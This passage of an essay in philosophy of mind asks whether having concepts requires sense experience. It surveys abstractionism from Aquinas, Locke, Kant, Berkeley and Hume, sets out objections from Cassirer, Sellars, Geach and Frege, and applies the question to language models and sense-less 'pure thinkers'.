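# Whether concepts require sense experience, and whether a system without senses could have them

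## What the question asks

A concept is a constituent of thought. Someone who thinks that Polaris is a star uses the concept STAR, and she uses it again when she thinks that Jupiter is not a star. (Capitals distinguish the concept from the stars themselves.) Particulars are individual things or events, such as Polaris or a single eclipse. Concepts are general, in that many things fall under STAR and many people can have it. For this reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* counts concepts among the universals.

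Everything a person sees or touches is a particular, so how does she come to have general concepts? On an old view, she gets them by abstraction, which means keeping what many particulars share and leaving out the rest. Abstractionism is the claim that all or most concepts come about in this way. If abstraction from sensed things is the only way to get a concept, a system without senses has no concepts, and since thinking requires concepts, it cannot think. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thinking requires the senses. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, lists Aristotle ("The soul never thinks without an image"), Aquinas and Hume among those who say it does. Among those who say it doesn't, he lists Plato, who held that we can think about the forms before we have senses and a body, and Descartes, who held that the pure intellect thinks independently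 of the senses.

### The argument under test

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Having a concept requires having abstracted it from particulars that one has sensed (the abstraction premise).
2. Some systems have no senses (the no-senses premise).
3. So those systems have no concepts.

The conclusion follows, provided that "concept" and "sense" keep the same meaning throughout.

Most opponents attack the abstraction premise. Concept nativists deny it because they think that many concepts are innate or come from innate learning mechanisms specialised for a subject matter. Philosophers who explain concepts by inferential role, the pattern of inferences into and out of the thoughts that contain a concept, also deny it. They think that a thinker who reasons in the right pattern has the concept, however she acquired it. Another objection is that people learn some concepts from other people's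 words. People get PURGATORY from books, stories and sermons, as Margolis and Laurence (2023) point out in *Concepts*, and nobody gets it by inspecting instances. An abstractionist can fairly reply that PURGATORY is a compound whose simpler parts did come from experience. The premise then covers only simple concepts, and the abstractionist must explain which concepts are simple.

Other theorists drop abstraction but still tie concepts to the senses. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz hold that human concepts consist of stored perceptual material. Proponents of grounding look for a connection to perception, action or the world that gives a symbol its meaning. Either group could restate the argument with a different first premise. Chalmers discusses a version on which language models (neural networks trained to predict text) lack genuine thought because genuine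 thought requires sensory capacities and they have none. This version has no step about abstraction, so refuting abstractionism doesn't refute it.

Fewer people dispute the no-senses premise. One can deny it for language models by arguing that a stream of incoming text is a kind of sense. That argument doesn't apply to a system with no inputs, such as the "pure thinkers" Chalmers imagines, which have never had senses or imagery.

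### What a concept is

Calling a concept a constituent of thought leaves open what sort of thing it is. Margolis and Laurence distinguish three main views, which the concept CAT can illustrate.

On the first view, the concept CAT is a mental representation, a word-like symbol that occurs in a person's head whenever she thinks about cats. This is the default view in cognitive science. Its defenders argue that it explains how people can think an unbounded number of thoughts, since they can combine a limited stock of symbols in unlimited ways. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that the meaning of a symbol in the mind also needs explaining, so positing one does not advance the explanation.

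Philosophers who share Dummett's suspicion tend to say that the concept CAT is an ability, perhaps the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Their critics reply that listing abilities does little to explain the mental processes behind them, or how there can be so many thoughts.

On the remaining view, CAT is an abstract object, usually what Gottlob Frege called a "sense", which is a way of presenting what one is thinking about. George Orwell was Eric Blair, but someone who knows that Orwell is Orwell can still learn that Orwell is Blair, because the two names have different senses that present the same man. Christopher Peacocke, who defends a view of this kind, adds that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire, and that these can hardly be representations in anyone's mind. Those who think concepts are representations reply that a *type*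 of symbol can exist without instances, much as a possible word can go unspoken.

What we are asking about a system without senses depends on what we take concepts to be. If concepts are representations, the question is whether the system contains internal symbols of the right kind. If they are abilities, the question is what the system can do, and the answer depends largely on how we describe the ability. For example, if telling cats from other things means telling them apart by sight, sound or touch, a system without senses fails half the test for CAT by definition, though it might still draw inferences about cats. If concepts are abstract objects, the question is whether the system can "grasp" them, a word that critics of the view regard as a metaphor that needs explaining.

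Philosophers who hold these views can disagree about artificial systems even when the senses are not at issue. Daniel Dennett remarked that it may make perfect sense to say that a chess computer thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. A philosopher who identifies thoughts with representations must treat this description as figurative or find a representation that Dennett missed. Someone who identifies concepts with abilities can take it more literally.

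### The generality constraint

Whatever concepts are, the same concept can occur in many thoughts, and in 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans made this a condition on having them. Let *a* and *b* stand for ways of thinking of individuals, and F and G for concepts that apply to individuals. According to Evans's generality constraint, anyone who can think "*a* is F" and "*b* is G" can also think "*a* is G" and "*b* is F". For example, anyone who can think that Tom is a cat and that Fido is hungry can also think that Tom is hungry. A creature that could think "Tom is a cat" only as a whole, and could not use its parts in other thoughts, would not have CAT as a constituent of its thought.

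How demanding the generality constraint is depends on details that Evans left open. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, identify three: what counts as being able to think a thought, as opposed to actually thinking it; whether entertaining a thought requires knowing what would make it true, or something less; and which new combinations the thinker must manage, and how many. Evans exempted combinations in which the predicate is of the wrong category for the subject, such as "Caesar is prime", and conceded that human thought may only approximate to the constraint. Clapp and Duhau conclude that the constraint is implausible even for people if read strongly on all three points, and close to trivial if read weakly on all three. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

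The constraint does not concern the senses or where a concept came from, so a system that had never sensed anything could in principle satisfy it. Satisfying it would not show that the system has concepts, because the constraint is only a necessary condition, and on a very undemanding reading of "entertain" a short program that pairs names with predicates would pass. A system that cannot recombine its supposed concepts does fail the constraint, but that test is unrelated to its lack of senses.

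### Four questions about one concept

If a woman has the concept WATER, we can ask how she acquired it, what her having it now consists in, what it is about, and whether she is aware of having it. The abstraction premise combines the questions of acquisition and possession, because it makes acquiring a concept in a certain way a requirement for having it. Philosophers of concepts generally separate these questions. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, distinguishes the question of what it is to possess a concept even from the question of what concepts are. Laurence and Margolis, in *Radical Concept Nativism*, argue that questions about content and cognitive development have to be considered together.

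An example that Chalmers takes from a 1966 article by Peter Unger shows why the way people acquire a concept does not settle what it takes to have one. With some details added, the example goes like this. A woman learns the concept TWO as a child by handling pairs of blocks. Later she loses every sense but can still work out that two and two make four. Now suppose a being exactly like her on the inside comes into existence fully formed, having never sensed anything. If it goes through the same inner steps and reaches the same answer, does it have the concept TWO?

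Many people will say yes. If they are right, possessing TWO does not consist in having learned it, from blocks or from anything else. Some philosophers will say no, because they think that all thought depends partly on relations to an environment, and the newcomer has had none. To reach that answer, they have to add a claim about what having a concept consists in. Both groups can accept the same story of how the woman learned TWO, so the story does not decide between them.

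A concept can be about a kind of thing that its owner has never sensed. Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, retells Colin McGinn's case of an imaginary planet where hydrogen and oxygen are so rare and widely scattered that they never combine. Chemists there know both elements and understand chemical bonding, and they theorise that the two could form H2O. Their concept H2O is about a substance that none of them has encountered, though it exists elsewhere in the universe. The case is limited, since these chemists have encountered both elements and presumably have ordinary senses.

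Using the concept WATER in a thought about rain is different from thinking "I have the concept WATER." The second thought seems to require extra concepts, such as a concept of thinking, though a person can presumably know just by reflecting that she has the concept WATER. Donald Davidson came close to linking the two. He argued that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief, because believing something involves understanding that one could be mistaken. Margolis and Laurence report that his reasons for making other concepts depend on the concept of belief are somewhat obscure.

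### What counts as sensing

"Sense" is as hard to define as "concept". Chalmers finds three ideas in it. Senses supply input from the outside world, they involve a rich kind of experience, such as the look of red or the feel of wool, and they involve analog or iconic representation. An analog representation varies with what it represents, as the height of mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. An iconic representation resembles what it represents part for part, as a picture does.

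Seeing a cat in daylight has all of these features. But imagery can occur without input, unconscious perception occurs without sensory experience, and a digital sensor need not represent anything in an analog format. Chalmers therefore counts anything with at least one of the features as sensing. He wants to argue that thought does not require sensing, and a broad definition makes that harder to show, which is fairer to his opponents. He includes the bodily senses, such as the sense of where one's limbs are, but leaves out introspection, at least at first.

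A language model receives text from outside, so it has a sense if a sense is any channel for outside input. By Chalmers's inclusive definition, then, language models have a sense, and the premise that they lack senses is false. They arguably lack one if a sense must deliver input in an analog or iconic format, because text reaches them as discrete symbols. The same is arguably true if a sense must involve experience, because there is no obvious reason to credit them with anything like the look of red.

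A defender of the argument can reasonably insist that real sensing requires experience or analog representation. But the abstraction premise must then use "sensed" in the same narrow way, and the defender has to explain why a concept needs experience or an analog format when information about the world can arrive without either.

### The sense-thought thesis

Chalmers uses the name "sense-thought thesis" for the claim that, necessarily, if someone thinks a thought at a given time, she was able to sense at that time or earlier. This form of the thesis allows a person to lose all her senses and carry on thinking. It fits Aquinas and Hume, who trace thought back to earlier sensing.

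A present-directed version of the thesis is closer to Aristotle's view. On this version, thinking requires a sensory capacity now, or at least a quasi-sensory one such as visual imagery, which usually derives from the senses but can outlast them. If the newly created being in Unger's case can think, it is a counterexample to the past-directed thesis, because it has never been able to sense. It could still be consistent with the present-directed thesis, because it may have come into existence with a working imagination.

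Each form of the thesis can apply to humans only or to every possible thinker. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted it for humans but not for every thinker, since they held that God and the angels think without senses. The argument that a system without senses cannot have concepts needs a version broad enough to include machines.

Evidence about people therefore bears directly only on the human thesis. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense, including bodily senses, from birth. He thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think, given standard biology and present medicine. (People sometimes mention Helen Keller, but she became deaf and blind after birth and still had touch, taste and smell.) If Chalmers is right, the reason could be that human brains need stimulation to develop, which would tell us little about a machine built differently. Finding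 that any number of humans need their senses would not prove the unrestricted thesis, though one human who thought without ever having sensed would refute both theses.

A related pair of claims concerns what concepts contain. Strong concept empiricism is the view that sensory experience or sensory representation is part of every concept, while weak concept empiricism is the view that it is part of some concepts. The weak claim is widely accepted for concepts like RED. It is compatible with a thinker who has TWO but lacks RED, so it doesn't support the conclusion that a system without senses has no concepts. The strong claim would support that conclusion if it held for every possible thinker.

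Abstractionism differs from both claims because it is about where concepts come from. Someone could hold that a child abstracts TWO from pairs of things but that the finished concept has nothing sensory in it, or that RED contains an innate sensory representation.

The best-known strong empiricists have limited their claims to people. Margolis and Laurence quote Prinz's thesis that "all (human) concepts are copies or combinations of copies of perceptual representations". Barsalou, as Chalmers notes, allows that artificial systems might have amodal concepts, which do not use the format of any particular sense.

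## How abstraction from particulars is supposed to work

According to Aristotle, people perceive particular things, remember them, and come to grasp something universal from many memories of things of one kind. Aquinas, Locke and Kant each developed this outline into a sequence of mental acts, but they disagree about what the acts are. George Berkeley doubted that anyone could form the abstract general ideas Locke described.

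### Aquinas: forms drawn from images

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas places Aristotle's view between those of Democritus and Plato. Democritus thought that bodies give off images that enter us, and that all our knowledge is just the effect of these images. Plato thought that the intellect knows things by sharing in Forms that exist apart from matter, and that the senses only rouse it. Aquinas agrees with Democritus that the senses contribute something to understanding, and with Plato that intellect and sense are different powers.

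Suppose a woman looks at an apple. Aquinas holds that her senses, because they work through bodily organs, acquaint her only with particulars, such as this apple's colour. She is left with a phantasm, an image of the individual apple that she can call up when it has gone. To get something general from the phantasm, she needs her "active intellect", the power to draw out what belongs to the kind and leave out what makes this apple an individual. The result is an "intelligible species", a likeness of the kind's nature, which she keeps in her "passive intellect". In the next question of the *Summa*, *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, Aquinas adds that nothing moves from the phantasm to the intellect in the way a body moves from one place to another. The phantasm stays where it was, and the active intellect produces a new likeness.

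According to Aquinas, we abstract an apple's colour when we consider it without attending to the apple. The colour never exists without the apple, but considering it alone involves no mistake, because being an apple is no part of what it is to be a colour. It would be a mistake to judge that the colour exists apart from the apple. Aquinas thinks Plato went wrong by supposing that whatever we can consider separately must exist separately.

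How much a person leaves out depends on the concept. To form the concept HUMAN, she leaves out the flesh and bones of any particular human but keeps flesh and bone in general, because they are part of what a human is. For concepts of numbers and shapes, she also leaves out qualities such as hot and cold or hard and soft. For BEING, ONE and POTENTIALITY, she can leave out even the thought of something that has a size or quantity.

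Aquinas holds that someone who has acquired HORSE still needs images to use it. In the present life, he says, we cannot actually understand anything except by "turning to the phantasms". *Aquinas's Abstractionism* points out that this requirement applies to using concepts we already have as well as to acquiring them. Aquinas therefore accepts a present-directed version of the sense-thought thesis for humans, as well as the past-directed one.

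Aquinas offers two pieces of evidence that we need mental images to think. When frenzy disturbs the imagination, or lethargy the memory, people cannot think properly even about things they already knew. And anyone who tries to understand something finds herself forming images to serve as examples. His explanation is that the human intellect is suited to natures that exist in matter. The nature of stone, for example, exists only in particular stones, so to know it fully we have to see it in an individual, and only the senses and imagination present individuals to us. He adds that we understand things that have no image, such as truth or God, by comparing them with bodies.

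The evidence from illness is weaker than it looks because Aquinas assumes that the intellect has no bodily organ, and that an injury can therefore hinder thought only through another power, such as imagination. If thinking depends directly on the brain, an injury could stop it whether or not thinking uses images.

To show that concepts come from sensing, Aquinas appeals to a man born blind. The Persian philosopher Avicenna had proposed that intelligible species flow into us from a separate, higher intellect, and that sensing only prompts us to turn to it. Aquinas objects that hearing or touch could then prompt the blind man to receive the species of colours, and he would know colours, which he clearly doesn't. Aquinas uses the same case against the view that we understand all things through innate species. The argument is reasonable against the view that *every* concept is innate or comes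 from above, but someone who said this only of NUMBER or CAUSE could agree with Aquinas about the blind man.

Aquinas calls sensory knowledge "in a way the material cause" of intellectual knowledge, meaning that the senses provide the material from which the active intellect must produce that knowledge.

### Locke: leaving out what differs

Locke, in *Of General Terms*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), starts from the claim that everything that exists is particular. Yet most words are general. They have to be, he argues, since nobody could remember a separate name for every crow and every grain of sand. If someone did name all the particulars she had met, people who had not met them would not understand her. General words get their meaning from general ideas, and people make general ideas by abstraction. (An "idea", for Locke, is whatever a mind has before it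 when it thinks.)

Locke gives his simplest example in an earlier chapter, *Of Discerning, and other operations of the Mind*. A person sees in chalk or snow today the same colour she saw in milk yesterday. She considers that appearance alone, without the time, the place or the other qualities that came with it. She makes it represent everything of its kind and names it "whiteness". From then on she uses it as a standard and counts whatever agrees with it as white.

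Abstraction leaves more out of complex ideas. Locke says that a child at first has ideas only of particular people and uses "nurse" and "mamma" for those individuals alone. Later she notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities, and she forms an idea that fits them all, which she calls "man". She does this by dropping what is peculiar to Peter, James, Mary and Jane and keeping what they have in common, without adding anything new. If she then drops the human shape and some other properties, she gets ANIMAL, a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion. Dropping sense and spontaneous motion as well gives her LIVING THING, and further omissions give her BODY, SUBSTANCE and finally BEING. Each more general idea is part of the ideas that fall under it.

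Aquinas, following Aristotle, had described children differently from Locke, saying that young children at first call all men "father" and only later tell one man from another. Like Locke, he holds that we sense particulars before we grasp anything universal, but he thinks that each power, sense and intellect, knows the more general before the less general.

Aquinas and Locke also disagree about what a general idea captures. Aquinas thinks that human nature really exists in each human being. Locke accepts that nature makes many things alike but calls the sorting of them "the workmanship of the understanding". In his view, even a general idea is itself a particular thing, and it is general because we use it to represent many things.

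Philosophers disagree about what "leaving out" amounts to. On one reading, abstraction is mental separation, in which the mind makes a new idea that lacks the differences. Someone who abstracts MAN then has an idea of a man with no particular height or complexion. Locke encourages this reading when he writes of "separating" circumstances from ideas and of making "a new distinct complex idea". On the other reading, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie defended in 1976, abstraction is selective attention. The idea of the milk stays complete, but the person attends only to its colour. This fits the whiteness example better. It also fits Locke's chapter on space, where he says that considering one thing without another is not the same as separating them, since a man may consider the sun's light without its heat.

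On either reading, Locke holds that senses are not enough for general ideas. He is "positive" that animals cannot abstract, although they have senses and, he thinks, reason a little about particulars. His evidence is that they use no general signs.

### Kant: comparison, reflection, abstraction

The *Jäsche Logic* (1800), a textbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled from Kant's lecture notes, divides the process into three acts. Comparison is setting representations side by side. Reflection is considering how several of them can belong together in one consciousness, which amounts to finding what they share. Abstraction is disregarding their differences.

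Kant gives the example of a person who sees a spruce, a willow and a linden. She first compares them and notes that their trunks, branches and leaves are different. She then reflects that all three have a trunk, branches and leaves. Finally, she abstracts from the size and shape of these parts, and so acquires the concept TREE.

Kant objects to the usual way of speaking, in which we abstract something, such as a colour from a cloth. He thinks we should say that we abstract *from* something, because abstracting is disregarding. Abstraction alone therefore produces no concept. It only marks the limits of a concept that comparison and reflection have produced. So the account depends mostly on the step at which the person finds that all three trees have leaves, and critics have charged that she could hardly find this without already having the concept LEAF.

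Kant also claims less for the process than Locke does. The three acts explain the form of a concept, meaning its generality, but not the source of its content, which Kant treats as a question outside logic. Elsewhere he argues that some concepts, the categories, do not come from experience.

### Berkeley's triangle

In the introduction to his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley describes the doctrine of abstraction before attacking it. According to the doctrine, the mind notices what all the extended things it perceives have in common and singles this out, forming an idea of extension that is neither a line, a surface nor a solid. Berkeley says he can form no such idea. He can imagine a hand apart from the rest of the body, but any hand he imagines has some particular shape and colour.

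Berkeley's best-known example comes from Locke. Locke had argued that general ideas do not come easily to children, and he used the triangle to show how much effort they take. In the passage Berkeley quotes, Locke says that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". He also calls it an idea in which parts of inconsistent ideas are put together.

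Berkeley asks his readers to look for an abstract idea of a triangle in their own minds. Any triangle they picture will have three equal sides, exactly two equal sides or no equal sides. It must fit one of these descriptions, and it cannot fit all of them at once.

Geometers nonetheless prove things about all triangles, so Berkeley has to explain how. He says a particular idea becomes general when we make it stand for all others of the same sort. A geometer may have in mind a right-angled triangle with two equal sides while she proves that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Her proof doesn't rely on that triangle's right angle or equal sides, so it also holds for triangles without them.

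Hume, in Book 1 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), accepts this account and adds a mechanism. We use one word for many resembling things, and hearing the word brings one of them to mind and triggers a habit of recalling others as we need them. Suppose someone hears "triangle", pictures an equilateral one and says that the three angles of a triangle are always equal. The habit will then bring isosceles and scalene triangles to mind, and she will see that she is wrong.

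Berkeley's argument succeeds against the separation reading of Locke, provided that ideas are images. We can leave a part out of an image, as when we picture a cup without its handle. But the proportion of a triangle's sides is not a part like the handle, and without it there is no triangle to picture. Images can perhaps be less definite than Berkeley supposed, since we can picture a crowd without picturing an exact number of people. That might allow for an idea of a triangle that is "none of these" particular kinds, but it does not explain how the idea could also be "all" of them.

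Berkeley's objection does not refute the selective-attention reading, as he conceded in the 1734 edition, where he added that a man may consider a figure merely as triangular without attending to the relations of its sides. Aquinas similarly says that we can consider an apple's colour and ignore the apple. Aquinas and Kant have a further defence, because neither thinks that a general concept is an image. A concept could leave a triangle's proportions unspecified without contradiction, as the description "closed figure with three straight sides" does.

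Anyone who holds that a particular image can represent a general kind must explain what determines which kind it represents. The same picture of an isosceles triangle could stand for all triangles, only isosceles triangles, or all plane figures, and nothing in the picture determines which. For Berkeley, it depends on which features the proof relies on, and for Hume, on which other cases the thinker is ready to call to mind. Both attribute the generality to how the thinker uses the image in reasoning.

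Berkeley and Hume also tie concepts to the senses. The particular ideas they put in place of Locke's general idea of a triangle are ideas of things like lines on paper, which the thinker has seen or imagined. Berkeley and Hume object to Locke's description of what abstraction produces. An abstractionist can give up that description and still hold that all our concepts begin with sensed particulars.

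### Hume's copies and the missing shade of blue

To explain where particular ideas come from, Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which are sensations, passions and emotions as we first have them, and ideas, which are the fainter images of these in thinking. His thesis, now known as the copy principle, is that every simple idea derives from a simple impression that it exactly resembles. He limits the thesis to simple ideas because a person can imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls without having seen one, by assembling it from simpler ideas. A simple idea, such as that of a shade of red, has no parts, so it can't be assembled in this way.

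Part of Hume's evidence is that impressions come before ideas. To give a child the idea of scarlet or sweetness, we show her something scarlet or let her taste something sweet. Nobody tries to produce the sensation by supplying the idea first. Hume also argues that people who have never had an impression lack the corresponding idea, so someone blind from birth has no idea of color, and someone who has never tasted a pineapple has no idea of its taste.

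Hume gives a counterexample to his own principle. A man has seen every shade of blue except one. When the other shades are laid out in order from darkest to lightest, he notices a larger gap between two neighbouring shades than between the rest. Hume thinks few will deny that the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination. In the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he says the case may prove that simple ideas "are not always, in every instance, derived from the correspondent impressions", but is too unusual to justify changing the general rule.

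Commentators have found Hume's treatment of the missing shade of blue casual, given how he wants to use the rule that simple ideas come from impressions. Nelson (1989), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed*, says it is obviously important for Hume's purposes that simple ideas always follow impressions resembling them. Hume proposes to test doubtful philosophical terms by asking which impression the supposed idea came from, and to dismiss a term if there is none. If a genuine simple idea can lack its impression, failing the test no longer proves that a term is empty.

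The exception is also less unusual than Hume suggests. Musical notes can be ordered by pitch just as shades can be ordered by lightness, so a note could be missing in the same way. Hume does not say how many shades could be missing before the man could no longer imagine them.

Still, the concession is limited, because the man works out the missing shade from its neighbours, all of which he has seen. One could repair the principle by saying that every simple idea derives either from a matching impression or from impressions close to it in an ordered series. Some commentators prefer to keep the principle as it stands and deny that the case is a real counterexample. Neither response gives someone who has never seen colour a way to form the idea of one, because she has no neighbouring shades to work from.

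### What remains for a system with no senses

Locke compares the understanding to a dark closet with a few small openings that let in pictures of things outside. A system that had never sensed anything would be like a closet whose openings had always been shut, so it would have no pictures to compare and no details to leave out of them.

Locke allows another source of ideas, which he calls reflection. A mind gets ideas of its own operations, such as comparing and abstracting, by noticing them. But he has in mind operations on ideas that came from sensation. A system without such ideas would not perform these operations, so it would have nothing to notice when it reflects.

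A system that received only text would be in a better position if incoming text counts as sensing, because it would have particular strings to compare. Kant does not specify what kind of representation his three acts start from, so one could apply them to the words "spruce", "willow" and "linden". No letter appears in all three, but each word has six letters, so the result might be the concept SIX-LETTER WORD rather than TREE. Comparing the sentences in which the words occur would yield much more, namely a pattern in how people write about trees. An abstractionist would then have to say whether grasping that pattern amounts to having the concept TREE.

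The argument about reflection also assumes that only sensation can give a mind something to operate on. Locke believed this about people, but he says only that external and internal sensation are the only passages to the understanding that he can find, and that if other men have innate ideas, "they have reason to enjoy them". Aquinas also limits his claim to human beings, whereas the abstraction premise has to hold for every possible thinker.

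Suppose a system came into existence already working on something other than sensory ideas, like the newly created being in Unger's example, which works out that two and two make four. If the system could also notice its own operations, it could, on Locke's account, form ideas of them. It might also get ideas of numbers, since Locke says elsewhere in the *Essay* that every idea within us, like every object outside us, suggests existence and unity, and he makes DOZEN by adding up units. Such a system could have ONE and DOZEN without ever having sensed anything, though it could not have WHITENESS.

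## What abstraction cannot explain

Kant's critics doubted that a person could find leaves on three different trees without already having the concept LEAF. Other critics think that for some concepts, such as NOT and TWO, a person would find nothing to abstract from. Unlike Berkeley's objection, these objections don't assume that ideas are images, so an abstractionist cannot avoid them by giving up Locke's view of ideas.

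### A ball, a book and a scarf

Suppose a child sees a red ball, a red book and a red scarf, and gets the concept RED by keeping what they share. The three objects also share many other features. Each is lighter than a piano, cheaper than a car and closer to the child than to the moon. Adding a red barn rules out the first two features, but indefinitely many remain, and abstraction doesn't explain why the child keeps redness rather than one of the others.

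The natural answer is that she attends to the colour. But to attend to the colour and ignore the weight, she must have some way of telling them apart. This suggests an argument:

1. To abstract RED from the three objects, the child must single out their redness from everything else they share.
2. To single out their redness, she must already treat them as alike in being red.
3. Anyone who treats things as alike in being red already has RED.
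4. So the child had RED before she abstracted it, and abstraction doesn't explain how she got it.

The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer (1923), in *Substance and Function and Einstein's Theory of Relativity*, defends something close to the second step. He argues against a psychological theory on which every perception leaves a trace, similar traces fuse, and the fused trace is the concept. Cassirer replies that the trace of yesterday's ball may be like today's impression of a book, but this likeness has no effect until the thinker recognises it. He adds that she cannot get the likeness from her senses, because the likeness between two colours is not a further content of sensation, as colours, tones and pressures are.

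A thinker could arrange the same objects by colour, by size or by the order in which she met them, so she must already have a rule for comparing them. An abstractionist may label the objects *aα*, *aβ* and *aγ* and say that the mind picks out the common *a*. In Cassirer's view, anyone who labels them this way has already put them in order, and so has presupposed the concept, "if not in its complete form, yet in its fundamental function".

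Finding a common feature would not be enough to form a good concept anyway. Cassirer borrows an example from Hermann Lotze, who grouped cherries with meat because both are red, juicy and edible. The grouping is accurate, but we learn nothing useful about cherries or meat from it. Aristotle could explain why it is a bad grouping, because he believed that things have real essences and that a good concept captures one of them. An abstractionist who gives up essences needs another reason to prefer CHERRY to RED, JUICY AND EDIBLE, and keeping what is common doesn't provide one.

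The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a stronger version of the circularity objection in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that people do not get the concept of a sort of thing by noticing things of that sort, because being able to notice them already involves having the concept. According to Sellars, Locke, Berkeley and Hume all assumed that a person who has a sensation of crimson is thereby aware of that exact shade as a sort that other things could belong to. They disagreed about how she gets from exact shades to the general idea RED. Sellars rejected the shared assumption. He thought a baby can have a sensation of crimson without being aware of anything *as* crimson, because that awareness requires a grasp of how to classify things and comes only with language.

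If both arguments succeed, Cassirer's therefore shows less than Sellars's. It shows that abstraction needs a prior principle of comparison, while Sellars's shows that abstraction needs the concept it was meant to produce. The third step is the most doubtful. A camera can sort red cars from blue ones, but few people would say that it has the concept RED. Sellars would agree, since he distinguished responding to red things from being aware that they are red. But if a creature can treat red things alike without having RED, perhaps abstraction can start from that ability.

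### NOT, OR and EVERY

In *Mental Acts* (1957), the British philosopher Peter Geach rejected abstractionism, holding that people acquire no concept by attending to one feature given in experience and ignoring the others. He thought that Aquinas's mature view in the *Summa* was also opposed to abstractionism, even though Aquinas used the word "abstraction". For Geach, concepts are abilities that people exercise in judging and typically express by using words intelligently, so he could ask of each concept whether singling out a feature would give someone the relevant ability.

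Logical concepts are his clearest cases. If abstraction needs a feature in experience to work on, and no such feature corresponds to NOT, then people who have the concept NOT did not get it by abstraction. Someone who sees that the cat is not on the mat sees a bare mat, and she would see the same bare mat if she noticed that no dog was on it. OR has no corresponding feature either. A tray may hold tea, coffee or both, but it holds no separate item that is tea-or-coffee. The same goes for EVERY, since a person who thinks that every crow is black has seen only some crows.

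Some abstractionists looked for the missing feature in feelings. Bertrand Russell connected OR with hesitation. Geach rejected such proposals, and they are unpromising. A host can offer tea or coffee without hesitating, and people hesitate over many things that involve no such alternatives. A feeling also doesn't explain what people can do with the concept. Anyone who has OR can infer from "the keys are in the car or the kitchen" and "they are not in the car" that they are in the kitchen, and attending to a feeling of hesitation doesn't seem to teach this inference.

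Locke's reflection may not explain how a mind gets the concept NOT. The proposal would be that the mind notices itself denying things and abstracts NOT from these acts. But if denying that the cat is on the mat is thinking that it is *not* on the mat, the mind had to use NOT before it could observe itself using it. Geach went further and thought that an "inner sense", which would show us our mental acts as the eyes show us colours, is a chimera.

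An abstractionist could also say that NOT is not a concept, and that the word only signals a special use of other concepts. On this view, "the book is not red" uses RED to reject something. Geach disagreed with this too. One difficulty is that people also use "not" without rejecting anything. Someone who says "If the book is not red, it is mine" may have no idea what colour the book is. Geach later made this kind of objection famous in other debates, and credited the point to Frege.

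### Relations, and RED as against COLOURED

According to Geach, abstractionists also ignore what is distinctive of relational concepts and could not explain it if they noticed. Direction is one example. "Tom is taller than Mary" and "Mary is taller than Tom" contain the same concepts, but at most one of them is true. Someone who looks at Tom and Mary sees a single arrangement, which makes it true both that Tom is taller and that Mary is shorter. If she attends only to that arrangement, she still needs to grasp which person comes first in the thought. An abstractionist could reply that she sees the difference in height as running from one person to the other, but this assumes that the experience has a good deal of order before abstraction begins.

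Geach thought that abstraction fails even for colours. The child who supposedly got RED from the ball should also be able to get COLOURED from it, by attending to its being coloured and ignoring its being red. But if she ignores the redness, she has no colour left to attend to. Locke got ANIMAL from MAN by dropping the human shape and some other properties. Nothing can be dropped from RED to leave COLOURED, because no property other than redness itself makes a coloured thing red.

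A puzzle from Schnieder illustrates the same difficulty. An evenly coloured lemon seems to have one colour, yet it is both yellow and lemon-yellow, and these are different colours. So an abstractionist who finds one colour feature in the experience of the lemon has to derive the concepts YELLOW, LEMON-YELLOW and COLOURED from that one feature.

Locke was aware of the problem. He says in the *Essay* that white, red and yellow have no simpler idea in common, and that we put them under "colour" only because they all enter the mind through sight. This changes the subject from what the child sees to how she sees it. It also fails for the concept Geach chose, CHROMATIC COLOUR, which applies to red and green but not to black, white or grey, even though all five enter through sight.

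Abstractionists, including Aquinas and Hume, have often replied that people born blind lack colour concepts. Geach rejected this argument, and it does prove less than they wanted. Even if sight is necessary for having the concept RED, sighted people might still get it from their experience by something other than abstraction.

### Number, and Frege's two cats

Geach thought abstractionism did not work even for school arithmetic. He pointed out that children learn to say the series "one, two, three" before they can count things with it. An abstractionist would expect them to count objects first and then reach the series by leaving the objects out.

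John Stuart Mill tried to derive arithmetic from experience. On his view, as Cassirer reports it, "1 + 1 = 2" describes what we have found whenever we put things together, so it would not be true in a world where a third thing always appeared when two came together. Geometry posed a problem for this view, because Mill said both that our mental images match what we have seen and that nothing we have seen or imagined matches the definitions. For example, a line is defined as having no breadth, but every line we can draw or picture has some. Cassirer concludes that people cannot get these concepts by selecting from what they sense, because what they sense does not contain them.

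Gottlob Frege, in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), asked what observed fact could correspond to the number 777,864, and remarked that nobody has ever seen or touched 0 pebbles. He also argued that a heap of things does not have a number in the way that it has a colour. The same object is one pack and fifty-two cards, so nobody can say how many it is without knowing what to count. Geach, in a passage quoted in *Identity and Cardinality*, endorses Frege's thesis that a number is always relative to a concept, and calls it nonsensical to speak of counting without counting some kind of thing. So a child who looks at the pack must apply the concept CARD before she could abstract FIFTY-TWO from it.

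An abstractionist might accept this and say that the child starts with things of one kind and then ignores how they differ. On a definition that goes back to Euclid, a number is a multitude of units, and some of Frege's contemporaries thought that we turn things into units by disregarding their differences. Frege considers a white cat and a black cat. His argument is a dilemma:

1. To get TWO from the cats, we either ignore all their differences or keep some of them.
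2. If we ignore all the differences, we are left at most with the concept CAT. There is only one such concept, so we don't have two of anything.
3. If we keep some differences, we still have a white cat and a black cat, or a cat here and a cat there. These are not identical units, and together they make a pair of cats. That pair is not the number two, which belongs equally to the moons of Mars.
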